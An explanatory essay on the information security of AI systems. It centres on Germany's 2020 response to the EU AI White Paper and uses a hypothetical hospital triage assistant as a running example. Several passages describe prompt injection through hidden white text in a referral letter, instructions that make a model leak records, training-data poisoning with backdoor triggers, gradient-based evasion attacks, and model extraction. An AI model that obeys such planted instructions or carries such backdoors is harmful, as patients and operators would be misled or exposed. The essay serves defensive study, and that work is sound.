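# Information security of AI systems against accidental bad inputs and deliberate manipulation

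## What information security means for a system that learns from data

In 2020, the German Federal Government defined information security for artificial intelligence as protection against both chance errors, such as those caused by unexpected user inputs, and targeted manipulation by attackers. The definition comes from the government's response to the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence. The government wanted information security to get more weight than the White Paper had given it. The White Paper, presented on 19 February 2020, set out policy options for spreading the use of AI in the European market and dealing with the risks, according to the December update of Germany's national AI strategy (German Federal Government, 2020). The response was public by 1 July 2020, when Global Government Forum reported on it in *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI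 regs* (2020).

People who study attacks on AI usually treat accidents as a separate subject. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, excludes failures that happen without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy. The German definition is broader. Whether that breadth is useful depends on how these systems fail, which depends in part on how developers build them.

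### Models, training and inference

A hypothetical hospital's emergency department uses an AI assistant to sort referrals. The assistant reads the family doctor's letter and any attached image, then proposes an urgency level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait), but a nurse makes the decision.

The core of the assistant is a model, a mathematical function that takes an input (here the letter and the image, both turned into numbers) and computes an output (here the level and a short reason). What the function computes depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside it. According to the government's statement, models in 2020 had millions of parameters. Large language models, which process and produce text, now have billions or more.

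A learning algorithm sets the model's parameters, rather than a programmer choosing them one by one. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a paper by three employees of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes the usual procedure. The developer picks an untrained model, a set of training data, a learning algorithm and the performance that the finished model has to reach. During training, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters and checks the result until the model reaches that performance. The developer then tests the model on data not used in training, because a good score on familiar examples is weak evidence that the model will work on new ones.

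For the hospital's assistant, the training data might be 200,000 old referrals, each with a label, the urgency level that an experienced nurse gave it. If $x_i$ is one of the $n$ referrals, $y_i$ its label and $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, training searches for a $\theta$ that makes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

small. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. Using the finished model on a new referral goes by the name of inference.

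The formula contains nothing about hearts or lungs. The assistant learns what it gets right about chest pain from the examples, so a fault in the examples causes a fault in its behaviour that nobody can trace to a wrong line of code. People usually cannot work out why such a system gave a particular answer, and Berghoff and colleagues conclude that nobody can be entirely sure it operates correctly even under normal circumstances. A supplier would usually start with a general language model that another company had trained on text from the web, then train it further on the hospital's referrals, so faults in either collection could affect the assistant.

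### One referral, and where it can go wrong

A family doctor refers a 58-year-old man who has felt pressure in his chest since the morning. She writes half a page, photographs his ECG (the trace of the heart's electrical activity) and sends both to the hospital, whose software passes them to the model. The model returns level 2 and a sentence about a possible heart attack. The hospital has also connected tools to the model, which are software functions it can call. One fetches earlier records, another enters the level in the waiting list, and a third pages the cardiologist on duty. The nurse reads the proposal, looks at the man and confirms it.

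That is the good outcome. The same referral could have ended badly at any stage, with or without an attacker.

| Stage | By mistake | Through an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Tired staff gave old chest-pain cases the wrong level | Someone slipped in false cases so that the model would learn a wrong level |
| Input | The ECG photograph is blurred | Someone altered the photograph, or hid instructions in the letter |
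| Model | A technician installed an outdated set of parameters | Someone at the supplier changed the parameters before delivery |
| Output | The waiting-list software treats 5 as the most urgent level | An intruder in the network changes the level on its way to the screen |
| Connected tools | The record search returns the file of a namesake | Hidden instructions make the model send the man's records to an outside address |

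The intruder who changes a level in transit needs no knowledge of machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to older cybersecurity taxonomies, while Berghoff and colleagues want defenders to look at the whole IT system that contains the model. The second view is clearly the relevant one for the man with chest pressure, because a wrong level delays his care by the same amount wherever the error arose.

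### The three security goals

IT security has long classified damage by whether the owner loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. The government's statement applied these three classical goals to an AI system over its whole life cycle.

Confidentiality means that nobody accesses data without authorisation. A medical prediction model loses confidentiality when an outsider recovers patient records from its training data. Integrity means that data are complete, correct and free of tampering, and for an AI system this extends to the model's behaviour. An attacker violates integrity by getting the assistant to propose level 5 for a man with a heart attack. Availability means that people can use a service or its data as intended whenever they need to. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that blocks legitimate messages after an attack.

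The spam filter is a slightly odd example of lost availability, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The filter is still running, but so many of its answers are wrong that it has become useless. An ordinary IT department would call this a large-scale loss of integrity, but AI researchers have settled on calling it a loss of availability. An energy-latency attack, as Vassilev and colleagues call it, is closer to the everyday sense of the term. In this attack, someone sends inputs that require so much computation that other users have to wait.

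They also note that their field tends to say "privacy" where older taxonomies say "confidentiality", and that the term covers leaks about the model itself as well as leaks of training data. Even if a hospital guards its records perfectly during training, someone may still be able to infer their contents by querying the finished model.

One technique can damage several goals. Vassilev and colleagues list hiding instructions in material that a language model will process under availability, integrity and privacy. Instructions hidden in a referral letter could stall the assistant, falsify a level or leak a file. Accidents can damage the same goals: a crashed server keeps the nurses waiting just as an attack would. This seems to be the best argument for the government's broad definition, because accidents and attacks belong on one list if the hospital starts from what it stands to lose.

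### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

Defending against the attackers on that list requires a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can say whether the assistant is secure, because no system withstands an attacker who can do everything.

An attacker usually has one of the three goals. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several capabilities an attacker may have: control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs during operation or the source code, or just the ability to send queries. A patient's cousin who forges a referral controls only one input. He cannot, for example, use poisoned training data to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. That would require control over some of the training examples as well as the later input that carries the trigger.

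How the attack proceeds depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Someone who has the model's parameters can prepare the image on their own computer, and the hospital notices nothing until the finished image arrives. The attacker computes how the score for level 2 would change if each pixel of the ECG photograph became slightly lighter or darker, shifts the pixels in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this until the proposed level changes. The mathematics is the same as in training, except that the attacker adjusts the image instead of the parameters. Researchers call this a white-box attack. A full white-box attack assumes that the attacker also knows the training data and the model's design.

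In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the assistant's answers, so they have to send an image, look at the level it returns, change the image and send it again. This can take many attempts, which the hospital can count, limit or find suspicious. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its design but not its parameters.

Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since these need only the interface that every user has. They justify white-box analysis mainly as a test against the worst case. That is reasonable, but a real attacker may come close to the worst case. If the supplier built the assistant on a language model whose parameters anyone can download, an attacker starts with much of the knowledge that white-box analysis assumes.

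### Accuracy, robustness, safety and security

Accuracy is the share of ordinary cases that the model gets right. If $D$ stands for the mix of referrals that the hospital normally receives, with $x$ a referral and $y$ its correct level, the model's error rate is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f_\theta(x)\neq y\big]$$

and accuracy is one minus that number.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working correctly when its inputs or surroundings differ from those for which its developers built it. Against an attacker one can write it in a similar way. Let $A(x)$ be all the versions of referral $x$ that the attacker could produce without changing the correct level. The error rate under attack is then

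$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{there is an } x'\in A(x)\text{ with } f_\theta(x')\neq y\big].$$

This rate is never lower than the ordinary error rate, because the attacker can always leave the referral unchanged. It can be far higher, even for a model with excellent accuracy, because the attacker needs only one version of each referral that the model gets wrong.

Writers disagree about what "robustness" covers. BSI's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, associates it with random changes to the input, such as dirty or damaged road signs, and treats attacks separately. Berghoff and colleagues also include maliciously crafted inputs. Vassilev and colleagues often use the word to mean simply the ability to withstand attacks. EU law separates robustness from cybersecurity. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little until one knows which changes the tester tried.

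Safety concerns harm to people, whatever the source. The assistant could be secure but unsafe if the hospital had decided that chest pressure in a man under 60 can wait and the model reproduced that decision. A leak of all 200,000 referral letters would be a serious security breach but would not delay anyone's treatment. Tampering with an urgency level compromises both security and safety.

### Cases between accident and attack

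The two halves of the German definition are harder to tell apart in practice than they look, because an event can have a deliberate cause even if nobody meant to harm the model, and the person who triggers an attack may not know they are doing so.

Suppose a nurse copies a referral from an e-mail into the assistant. At the end of the letter, in white type on a white background, the sender has added a sentence telling the assistant to propose level 1. To the nurse, this is an unexpected input, and if the wrong patient goes first, she will blame a glitch. But the sender, perhaps a desperate relative with nothing against the hospital, meant to steer the model. This is a prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that a language model reads so that the model follows them instead of its user or operator. It is an attack even though the nurse is innocent. Checking her password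 or training her to enter data carefully does not help. A useful defence has to start from the fact that an outsider wrote the text.

A sticker on a stop sign is harder to classify. Suppose a teenager covers part of the lettering with a band's sticker. He acted on purpose, but he was not thinking about cars with cameras, so for the car's recognition system the sign is an unexpected input, like the dirty signs that the BSI mentions. If somebody had instead tested hundreds of designs on a copy of the model and printed the one that worked, the sticker would be an evasion attack, an alteration of the input that makes a trained model misjudge it. A sticker could also trigger a backdoor. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a stop sign with a yellow post-it. An attacker has put manipulated images into the training set, so the model mistakes this sign, and no other, for a speed limit of 100.

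A photograph of the sign may not show whether a sticker on it was a prank, a design optimised against the model, or the trigger for a backdoor, and each has to be investigated differently. Tests with random stickers of many shapes and sizes would give a fair idea of how often pranks cause trouble, but they would miss an optimised design. To find a backdoor, the developer has to examine the training data, because the model behaves normally on the usual test images.

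Web spam is harder still to classify as an accident or an attack. Suppose a seller of food supplements publishes ten thousand pages claiming that chest pressure is nearly always indigestion. A company collects these pages as training text for a language model, and the resulting assistant becomes slightly too ready to dismiss possible heart symptoms. The seller meant to deceive shoppers and search engines, not the model. The effect still resembles data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupting examples to a model's training data. But spam should be easier to filter out. Removing duplicates and low-quality pages should catch much of it, because the seller, unlike a poisoner, has no reason to study the developer's filter and write pages that pass it. Careless labelling can do similar damage without any intent to deceive, and Berghoff and colleagues cite data sets in which up to 30 per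 cent of the labels may be wrong.

Intent matters for the choice of defence mainly because an attacker can deliberately repeat an input that causes a failure. Accidents happen at some rate, which can be estimated from a large enough sample of realistic cases. Suppose one referral in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the assistant propose level 5 for a seriously ill patient. A department that receives 100 referrals a day would see the phrase about once in a hundred days, and the nurse may well catch the error. A test on 2,000 referrals would miss the phrase about four times in five. If nobody is trying to exploit the assistant, the hospital might accept that risk. But an attacker who finds the phrase will put it in every letter he sends, so the rate of one in 10,000 will no longer hold.

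Once the hospital blocks the phrase, the attacker can look for another. If he knows how the block works, he can design the next letter to get around it, which makes it an adaptive attack. Accidental faults, such as dirt on a road sign, don't adapt to a defence. When the hospital chooses a defence, it should therefore find out whether anyone stands to gain from getting past it. Staff often won't know at the time whether an error was accidental or deliberate, and a nurse who doubts a level 5 should see the patient either way.

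## What the White Paper proposed and why the German government wanted more

The Commission's White Paper mentioned both accidents and attacks, but the German government complained that the Commission gave them too little weight.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, used its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to describe several options and invite comments from governments, companies, researchers and anyone else interested. Part of the paper dealt with research, skills and investment. The rest sketched a legal framework, with new binding requirements only for high-risk applications.

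An application would normally have counted as high-risk if it belonged to a sector where the Commission expected significant risks, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use was also risky. The Commission gave a hospital's appointment system as an example of a use that would not qualify, because a flaw in it would not normally be serious enough to justify legislation. The assistant that sorts emergency referrals would presumably have qualified, since a wrong urgency level can kill a patient. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a public square, were among the uses that would have counted as high-risk in any sector.

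For high-risk applications, the Commission proposed requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, plus special rules for uses such as biometric identification. It did not list information security under a separate heading.

### Errors, attacks and cyber threats in the White Paper

Most of what the Commission proposed on the subject comes under "Robustness and accuracy". Developers should think about risks in advance, systems should behave reliably as intended, and everyone involved should take all reasonable measures to keep harm small. The Commission then listed four elements that "could be considered":

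- Systems are robust and accurate in all phases of their life cycle, or at least correctly reflect how accurate they are.
- Their outcomes are reproducible.
- They can deal adequately with errors or inconsistencies in all phases of the life cycle.
- They are resilient against overt attacks and against subtler attempts to manipulate data or the algorithms themselves, with mitigating measures in such cases.

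The element on errors covers much of what the German government called chance errors, but probably not all. A referral with a date of birth in the future contains an error, and a system that handles it adequately would ask for a correction. A letter about a disease that never appeared in the training data is also an unexpected input, even if it contains no errors or inconsistencies.

The element on attacks covers a broad range of manipulation. An attacker can manipulate data by altering an input or poisoning the training data, and can manipulate the algorithm by changing the model's parameters before delivery.

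The White Paper also discusses cyber threats elsewhere, mostly as a problem for existing law. In a footnote, the European Commission counted cybersecurity among the safety issues that AI raises. It listed cyber threats and loss of connectivity among the risks that EU legislation did not explicitly address, and noted that such risks could arise after the sale, through a software update or because the product kept learning. It wanted to use the experience of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to assess the threats to AI. Manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products, but the Commission saw some uncertainty about how far a weakness in cybersecurity counted as a defect.

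The most concrete example, again in a footnote, is a children's smart watch. The watch may not directly harm the child, but if its security is poor, someone else can use it to get access to the child. The authorities that supervise product markets may find it hard to step in, because the danger does not come from the watch itself.

### What the German government asked for

The German Federal Government (Bundesregierung) replied with a 28-page statement. It agreed with most of the White Paper and welcomed the catalogue of requirements, including the one on robustness. The statement's passage on information security is less than a page long and opens with a mild, general request to give the subject more weight.

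The German government considered a mandatory high standard of IT security indispensable for high-risk AI systems. It wanted to secure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the AI system over its whole life cycle. It wanted developers to consider attack detection in their risk assessment, and called for new methods where existing ones fall short. It also wanted AI systems to be protected from attackers who extract data or inject corrupting data.

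| Subject | European Commission | Bundesregierung |
|---|---|---|
| Chance errors | Systems deal adequately with errors or inconsistencies | Protection from chance errors, for example through unexpected user inputs |
| Attacks | Resilience against overt attacks and subtler manipulation of data or algorithms | Protection from targeted manipulation, with attack detection considered in the risk assessment |
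| Level of protection | Details to follow, partly through technical standards | A mandatory high IT-security standard for high-risk systems |
| Confidentiality | Protection of personal data during use, and of trade secrets in the records | Confidentiality of the AI system as a whole, and protection from data extraction |
| After the sale | Updates and self-learning can create new risks | Prompt security updates, and coordination between manufacturers and operators |

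Much of the difference is one of emphasis. The Commission was also considering all four of its elements as mandatory legal requirements. The government wanted the Commission to commit to what it had offered as an option, as one would expect in a reply to a consultation.

The gap is larger for confidentiality. The four elements mainly concern whether a system gives correct and reproducible answers. In an extraction attack, someone uses the model's answers to recover training data or build a working copy of the model, and this can succeed even if every answer is correct. Only the Commission's general wording about attacks could cover that case, and it mostly concerns manipulation. The Commission also wanted to protect personal data during use, which would help patients whose letters leak but not a supplier whose competitor copies the model, because the copy need not contain personal data.

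The German government's statement also included measures that support its security demands. The government wanted IT-security rules to prevent unauthorised access to, or use or manipulation of, any training data that the law obliged companies to keep for inspectors. It also wanted records of each version of data and software, so that an inspector could later reconstruct what had changed. It proposed a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report accidents and incidents.

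More important for suppliers, the German government supported a mandatory conformity assessment, which checks whether a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The government thought this assessment could cover every requirement. Under its proposal, a supplier would have had to show that a referral assistant was secure before any hospital could buy it.

### The argument, premise by premise

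The government first observed that AI systems often classify data by different features from those a person would use, which opens up attacks that people find hard to recognise. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign model whose training photographs of yield signs contained a text tag, "@yieldphoto". The model learned to rely on the tag, so it may fail on photographs without it, and an attacker who knows this can exploit it. A person would see the tag but not find it suspicious. In other attacks, the change to the image is too small for anyone to see.

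This premise is well supported, including by experiments with altered images. The government did not even need the part about people because, as Berghoff and colleagues point out, an attacker can make obvious changes wherever nobody looks at the inputs, for example in the automatic analysis of network traffic.

The next premise concerns complexity. According to the Bundesregierung, models with millions of trainable parameters and equally numerous possible inputs are beyond the control of classical IT-security methods. "Equally numerous" is a huge understatement. Berghoff and colleagues give figures for LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits and has about 60,000 parameters. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits each, so the number of possible inputs is

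$$2^{28\cdot 28\cdot 8}=2^{6272}\approx 10^{1888}.$$

A tester who tried a billion images a second would need more than $10^{1871}$ years. VGG-16, a network for colour photographs with about 135 million parameters, has $2^{1204224}$ possible inputs, a number with more than 360,000 digits.

The premise about complexity depends on whether people can understand the model, because a large number of possible inputs is not enough to establish it. An ordinary program that reads images of the same small size has just as many possible inputs, and nobody tests it by trying them all. A programmer can read the code, see, for example, that it rejects every file above a certain size, and so know what happens to all such files. The number of inputs becomes a security problem when nobody can reason about them in groups like this.

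The government's sentence is also too sweeping. Many attacks on AI systems are variants of familiar IT problems, and Berghoff and colleagues think that traditional measures can deal with a lot of them. Digital signatures, for example, can reveal whether someone changed a data set on its way to the developer. In their view, evasion attacks and data poisoning were the threats that lacked a reliable remedy in 2020. The government asked for new methods only where needed, so it probably did not mean to dismiss the old ones, but a literal reader could think it did.

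The German government wrote that some classes of algorithms can be explained only to a limited extent or not at all, and that these need legal and technical precautions that meet the demands of IT security. Explainability matters for security because, according to Berghoff and colleagues, if nobody can interpret a model, defenders can essentially discover an attack only when the model behaves wrongly. They therefore see no sign of a backdoor before its trigger appears.

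The government did not mention the alternative of choosing a model that people can read. For data in tables, as in much of finance and healthcare, Berghoff and colleagues report that decision trees and lists of rules perform better than complex models in most cases. These simpler models cannot match complex ones on images and speech. Berghoff and colleagues recommend the least complex model that solves the problem well enough. A law could require developers to justify using an unreadable model before they explain how they protect it. Explaining a model's output is only a partial solution, because an attacker can craft inputs that completely change the explanation without changing the output.

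The German government concluded from this that without a mandatory high security standard, AI systems would pose considerable risks, including injury and death, interference with fundamental rights, and discrimination. Few would dispute that insecure systems in hospitals or cars can hurt people, but the case for a mandatory standard also assumes that suppliers will not provide enough security unless the law makes them.

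The government did not state this premise, but there is a fair case for it. A hospital cannot tell from a demonstration whether a model contains a backdoor, so a supplier who spends money to prevent one will find it hard to charge more. The patient who would suffer the harm has no part in the purchase. The children's watch in the White Paper looks like a product of such a market. Still, the government gave no evidence and named no incident.

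It is unclear whether anyone could meet such a standard. Elsewhere in the statement, the government wrote that fundamental questions about the robustness and security of AI still needed research. Berghoff and colleagues were unsure whether anyone would ever be able to formally certify that an arbitrary AI system works correctly. They compared a possible approval test to a driving test, which enforces a certain standard but does not guarantee that a driver will never cause an accident. The German demand seems most workable if it is read as asking for a test of this kind. A law can require specified tests and precautions and make the supplier disclose the remaining risk, but it cannot usefully require a proof that nobody knows how to give.

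### Updates and operators

The third part of the statement, on safety and liability, deals with products already in use. The German government wrote that an AI system can stay secure in the long run only if those responsible promptly write and install an update whenever a new vulnerability is discovered. It wanted manufacturers to state minimum requirements for the IT systems into which customers integrate their products, and to develop those products to the state of the art, taking information security into account for their whole life.

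The manufacturer is responsible for writing updates, but the operator, such as the hospital in the referral example, often has to install them. The government saw a gap in the law here. In its view, EU product-safety law already covered cyber risks, but it applied to how manufacturers designed and built products and ended when a product went into service, so it could not oblige operators to do anything. The government saw the same gap with data. It agreed with the Commission that data quality had to be maintained for as long as a product was in use, and pointed out that only the operator could ensure this.

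This can matter in practice. Suppose the supplier learns in March that a certain phrase in a referral letter makes the assistant reveal other patients' records, and sends out a corrected version within a week. The hospital delays installing it until summer because its technicians first want to try it with the waiting-list software. The records stay exposed for months even though the supplier acted promptly.

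The Commission had considered provisions that would require companies in the supply chain to cooperate with users. The government doubted that product-safety law could achieve this alone, because operators' duties fell under occupational safety law instead. It suggested linking the law on supplying products more closely with the law on operating them. It also wanted uniform cybersecurity requirements for all hardware and software products that can connect to a network, preferably in one legal act for all sectors, with exceptions where a sector needed them.

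On liability, the government thought a fair balance should take into account whether the manufacturer had provided security updates and told the injured person about them. In that case, the injured person might have had duties too. That makes sense for the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner who ignores a warning, but a patient harmed by an unpatched hospital system would have had no update to install.

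### Realistic tests and unrealistic inputs

The German government wanted testers to use realistic scenarios as a rule when evaluating robustness, which fits badly with the demand for protection from attackers that immediately follows. It took a similar position on training data. The Commission had suggested data sets that cover all relevant scenarios needed to avoid dangerous situations. The government replied that people can only work from recognisable and realistic risks, and that it might be appropriate to require no more than that.

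This is sensible for accidents, because no developer can list and prepare for every odd letter that a doctor might write. An attacker, however, looks for inputs that would almost never occur otherwise. Berghoff and colleagues note that adversarial examples, the altered inputs of an evasion attack, are commonly so improbable that they rarely arise by chance, but attackers can search for them efficiently. A test with realistic images will therefore miss nearly all of them, just as a test with ordinary referrals can miss a rare phrase that an attacker then puts in every letter.

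The government also wanted testers to be able to consider theoretically conceivable scenarios, even if this could lead to a ban on using the system, so its statement does not contradict itself. But testers would not be required to consider these scenarios, and a supplier who wants to pass is unlikely to volunteer for the harder test.

The passage on training data has no such exception, which matters for adversarial training, one of the best-known defences. Developers compute adversarial examples and add them to the training data, so the model learns from inputs that are unrealistic by design. A rule that covered only realistic scenarios would allow adversarial training but not require it.

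The difficulty largely disappears if "realistic" describes the attacker rather than the input. A relative who wants a patient to be seen sooner could realistically use a computer to try ten thousand versions of a letter, and the version that works may look like nothing a doctor has ever written. Berghoff and colleagues suggest judging how realistic an attack is mainly by the resources it requires, which depend among other things on how much of it the attacker can automate and whether he has to be there in person. A sensible attacker chooses the route that requires the fewest resources. If the hospital secures its network, that route may become attacking the model, so the list of realistic attacks needs regular revision. The government's wording allows this reading, but it would also let a supplier test only with ordinary letters.

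The government was similarly optimistic about unpredictable systems, writing in its statement that it knew of no AI system whose developers could not fully fix the permissible range of results in advance. Such limits are useful for a robot arm, which should never exceed a certain speed whatever its model computes. They are much less useful for the referral assistant, because level 5 is a permissible result even when it is dangerously wrong.

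### The BSI paper and the strategy of 2018

Much of the government's reasoning was already in the paper by Berghoff and colleagues, dated 20 March 2020, a little over three months before the press reported on the statement. Both texts apply the three security goals to AI and stress the millions of parameters, the difficulty of interpreting models and the need to consider the whole life cycle. The paper also gives a reason for attack detection that is missing from the statement. Berghoff and colleagues thought that reliably detecting attacks might be a more realistic first step than preventing them. A system that detects an attack can raise an alarm or pass the suspicious input to a person, which would suit a hospital but not a car that drives itself without human help.

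The BSI is a federal agency, so its experts may well have contributed to the statement. But the government cited no source for the security passage, and the ideas were not unique to the BSI. The paper largely reviews published research, which anyone drafting a statement could have read.

Berghoff and colleagues concentrate on integrity and largely leave confidentiality aside, while the German government explicitly asked for protection from data extraction. Berghoff and colleagues also write that well-trained systems cope well with natural circumstances in many cases, but that their robustness to attacks is a much more serious problem. The government included both accidents and attacks in its definition and did not indicate which worried it more.

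The link to Germany's AI strategy is looser. The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour jointly developed the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) after an online consultation. In its 2020 statement, the government referred to the strategy at the beginning, when stating the aim of making Germany and Europe a leading location for AI, but not in the passage on information security.

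The German Federal Government's *Key points AI Strategy* (July 2018) attributed recent progress in machine learning to exponential growth in hardware capabilities, which made it possible to process large volumes of data. By 2020, the government was citing the size of the resulting models as a reason why classical IT security could not control them.

The two texts agree more closely on risk classes. In the key points, the government promised to act on the recommendations of its Data Ethics Commission. That body called for five levels of regulation, as the European Commission noted in the White Paper. In its 2020 statement, the government asked for a scheme with more than two levels.

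### Reactions and objections

Press reports in the summer of 2020 mentioned security only briefly. Justicia's *Germany calls for tightened AI regulation at EU level* (2020), a short online notice, says the German government wanted to "tighten up on security", but the concern it describes is that only high-risk applications would have to meet special requirements. Global Government Forum also reported the demands on data storage and human supervision. Neither reported the definition of information security or the argument behind it.

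The Commission had already named both threats in the White Paper. The German government only asked for them to be given more weight, and it made additional points on data extraction, attack detection and the duties of operators. A consultation paper need not contain the detail of a draft law, and the Commission had announced that it would specify its requirements further. But changes are easiest to make during a consultation, and the Commission had invited member states to suggest them.

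In *Germany Wants EU to Double Down on Idea That Would Hinder the AI Economy*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Eline Chivot (2020) objected that stricter rules would hamper innovation. She criticized the wider German position and did not mention information security. She argued that extending the rules to lower-risk systems would do little for consumers, whom existing law already protects, while raising companies' compliance costs and liability. Small firms would need longer to bring products to market, some companies might launch elsewhere, and many existing applications would have to leave the market until someone had assessed their risks.

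Part of Chivot's criticism overlooks what the German government had written. She objected to examining dating apps as strictly as credit scoring tools, but the government had asked for requirements graded by the size and likelihood of the damage, with no specific controls for applications that cannot do harm. It had proposed assessing products before their sale and products already on the market that change substantially, so her fear of mass withdrawals seems exaggerated. The mandatory IT security standard was meant only for high-risk systems.

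Chivot's more general point does apply to that standard. She considered even the Commission's conformity assessments unnecessary, since AI systems already had to comply with various European laws, and she expected the assessments to slow suppliers down and make customers suspicious of the technology. If she was right, an additional security examination would make both problems worse. But she gave no figures for the costs, and existing law had the gaps that both the Commission and the government described. A hospital may also be more willing to buy an assistant that has passed a serious security test.

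German industry had similar worries about the White Paper's general direction. In its *Response to the 2020 European Commissions White Paper on AI* (2020), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, warned against focusing too much on risk and wanted regulation only where needed. In September 2020, the governing parties' parliamentary groups in the Bundestag put forward their own motion on the White Paper, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020). Bitkom (2020), the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed parliament's wish for more emphasis on the opportunities of AI and for differentiated regulation in Europe.

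The government shared some of these concerns. It wrote that security standards must not unreasonably hinder the development of innovative systems, and it considered exemptions for research and for emergencies such as a pandemic. But it did not define a "high" standard. It did not specify which attackers a system should withstand, how to test it or what failure rate was acceptable. Without these details, neither suppliers nor Chivot could estimate the cost of compliance.

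## Unexpected inputs when nobody is attacking

An input is unexpected if the developers did not foresee it and nobody designed it to cause an error. Examples include an empty file and a clear letter about a rare disease, but a check that rejects empty files will let the letter through.

### Malformed, degraded, unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs

A malformed input breaks the format that the software expects. Suppose a fault in the family doctor's computer sends the hospital an empty letter. An ordinary program would probably stop with an error message when it couldn't find the patient's name. The referral assistant can continue, because the software around the model turns any input into numbers, and the model can compute an urgency level from any numbers. Since the letter is empty, the model will tend to propose a level that was common in the training data.

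A degraded input has the right format but has lost information or picked up noise, for example because the ECG photograph is blurred or the doctor typed in a hurry. Typing errors can affect a language model more than one might expect, because the software splits text into tokens, short strings of characters that the model handles as units, and "angnia" produces different tokens from "angina". A nurse would recognise the misspelt word, but the model handles it correctly only if it has learned from other misspelt text that the two mean the same.

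Some inputs contain no errors but fall outside the range of the training data. If the hospital trained its assistant on adults and then receives a letter about a newborn, the model may treat a heart rate of 140 as alarming, although it is normal for a baby. If the hospital opens a children's ward, the whole mix of cases changes, which researchers call distribution shift. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) mention a different scanner model or radiation dose as changes that a medical system may have to withstand. The supplier's old test set won't reveal a shift because its cases come from the old mix.

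An ambiguous request can be well formed and ordinary. For example, a nurse might type "cancel his old appointment" for a patient who has two. The right action depends on a fact that isn't in the request and that training on appointments can't supply, so the assistant has to look it up or ask.

### Why the model answers anyway

The assistant's model gives each of the five urgency levels a raw score $z_k$, and a standard formula turns the scores into percentages:

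$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{z_j}}.$$

The percentages always add up to 100, and they depend only on the differences between the scores. If level 2 scores 5 and the other four levels score 2, level 2 gets about 83 per cent. If someone attaches a photograph of their lunch, and level 2 scores −40 while the others score −43, level 2 still gets about 83 per cent, so the percentages cannot show that all five answers are poor.

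Training does not correct this, because the loss measures errors only on the referrals in the training set. A developer could add a sixth answer, "cannot tell", but would need training examples of it, and nobody can collect examples of everything that might go wrong.

A language model that answers in words picks each token using the same kind of percentages. It can write "I cannot read this ECG" only if training has made that sentence likely after an unreadable ECG. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, argue that rewarding models for completed tasks makes them more likely to act than to hold back.

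A model can answer correctly without using the damaged input. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which take an image and a text together. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, one model scored 88 per cent with the images and about 40 per cent without them. Some of those correct answers without images were surely lucky guesses, and others may have followed from the wording of the question. Similarly, the referral assistant could propose a plausible level from the letter alone, and the nurse would not know that the ECG had contributed nothing.

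### Tests with damaged images

The best-known test of degraded images has lost some of its value. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and damaged them in 15 ways, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. They called the result ImageNet-C. If $C$ is the set of corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in practice, a model's corruption robustness is

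$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big],$$

its average accuracy on corrupted images. An attacker's choice of the worst alteration plays no part in it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich reported their results relative to AlexNet, a network from 2012. On corrupted images, the later ResNet-50 made about 77 per cent as many errors as AlexNet. But ResNet-50 was also much better on clean images, with an error rate of 24 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5. If we count only the errors that the corruption added, ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet, at 105 per cent. Hendrycks and Dietterich also rescaled pictures in tiny steps, and the smaller ResNet-18 changed its answer between steps about 16 per cent of the time.

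ImageNet-C tested networks on unfamiliar input because they had trained only on clean photographs. Today's models train on images from across the web, where blurred and badly compressed pictures are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found such pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images. A high score on ImageNet-C may now mean only that the model trained on similar corruptions. The researchers therefore devised six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with patches like stickers.

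One study tested 58 models and 19 people, who had two and a half seconds to look at each image. The best models matched or beat the best people, which counts against the idea that models always fail on unfamiliar input. But performance varied greatly between models, and one large model recognised 99.8 per cent of the undamaged images but only 25 per cent of those covered with stickers.

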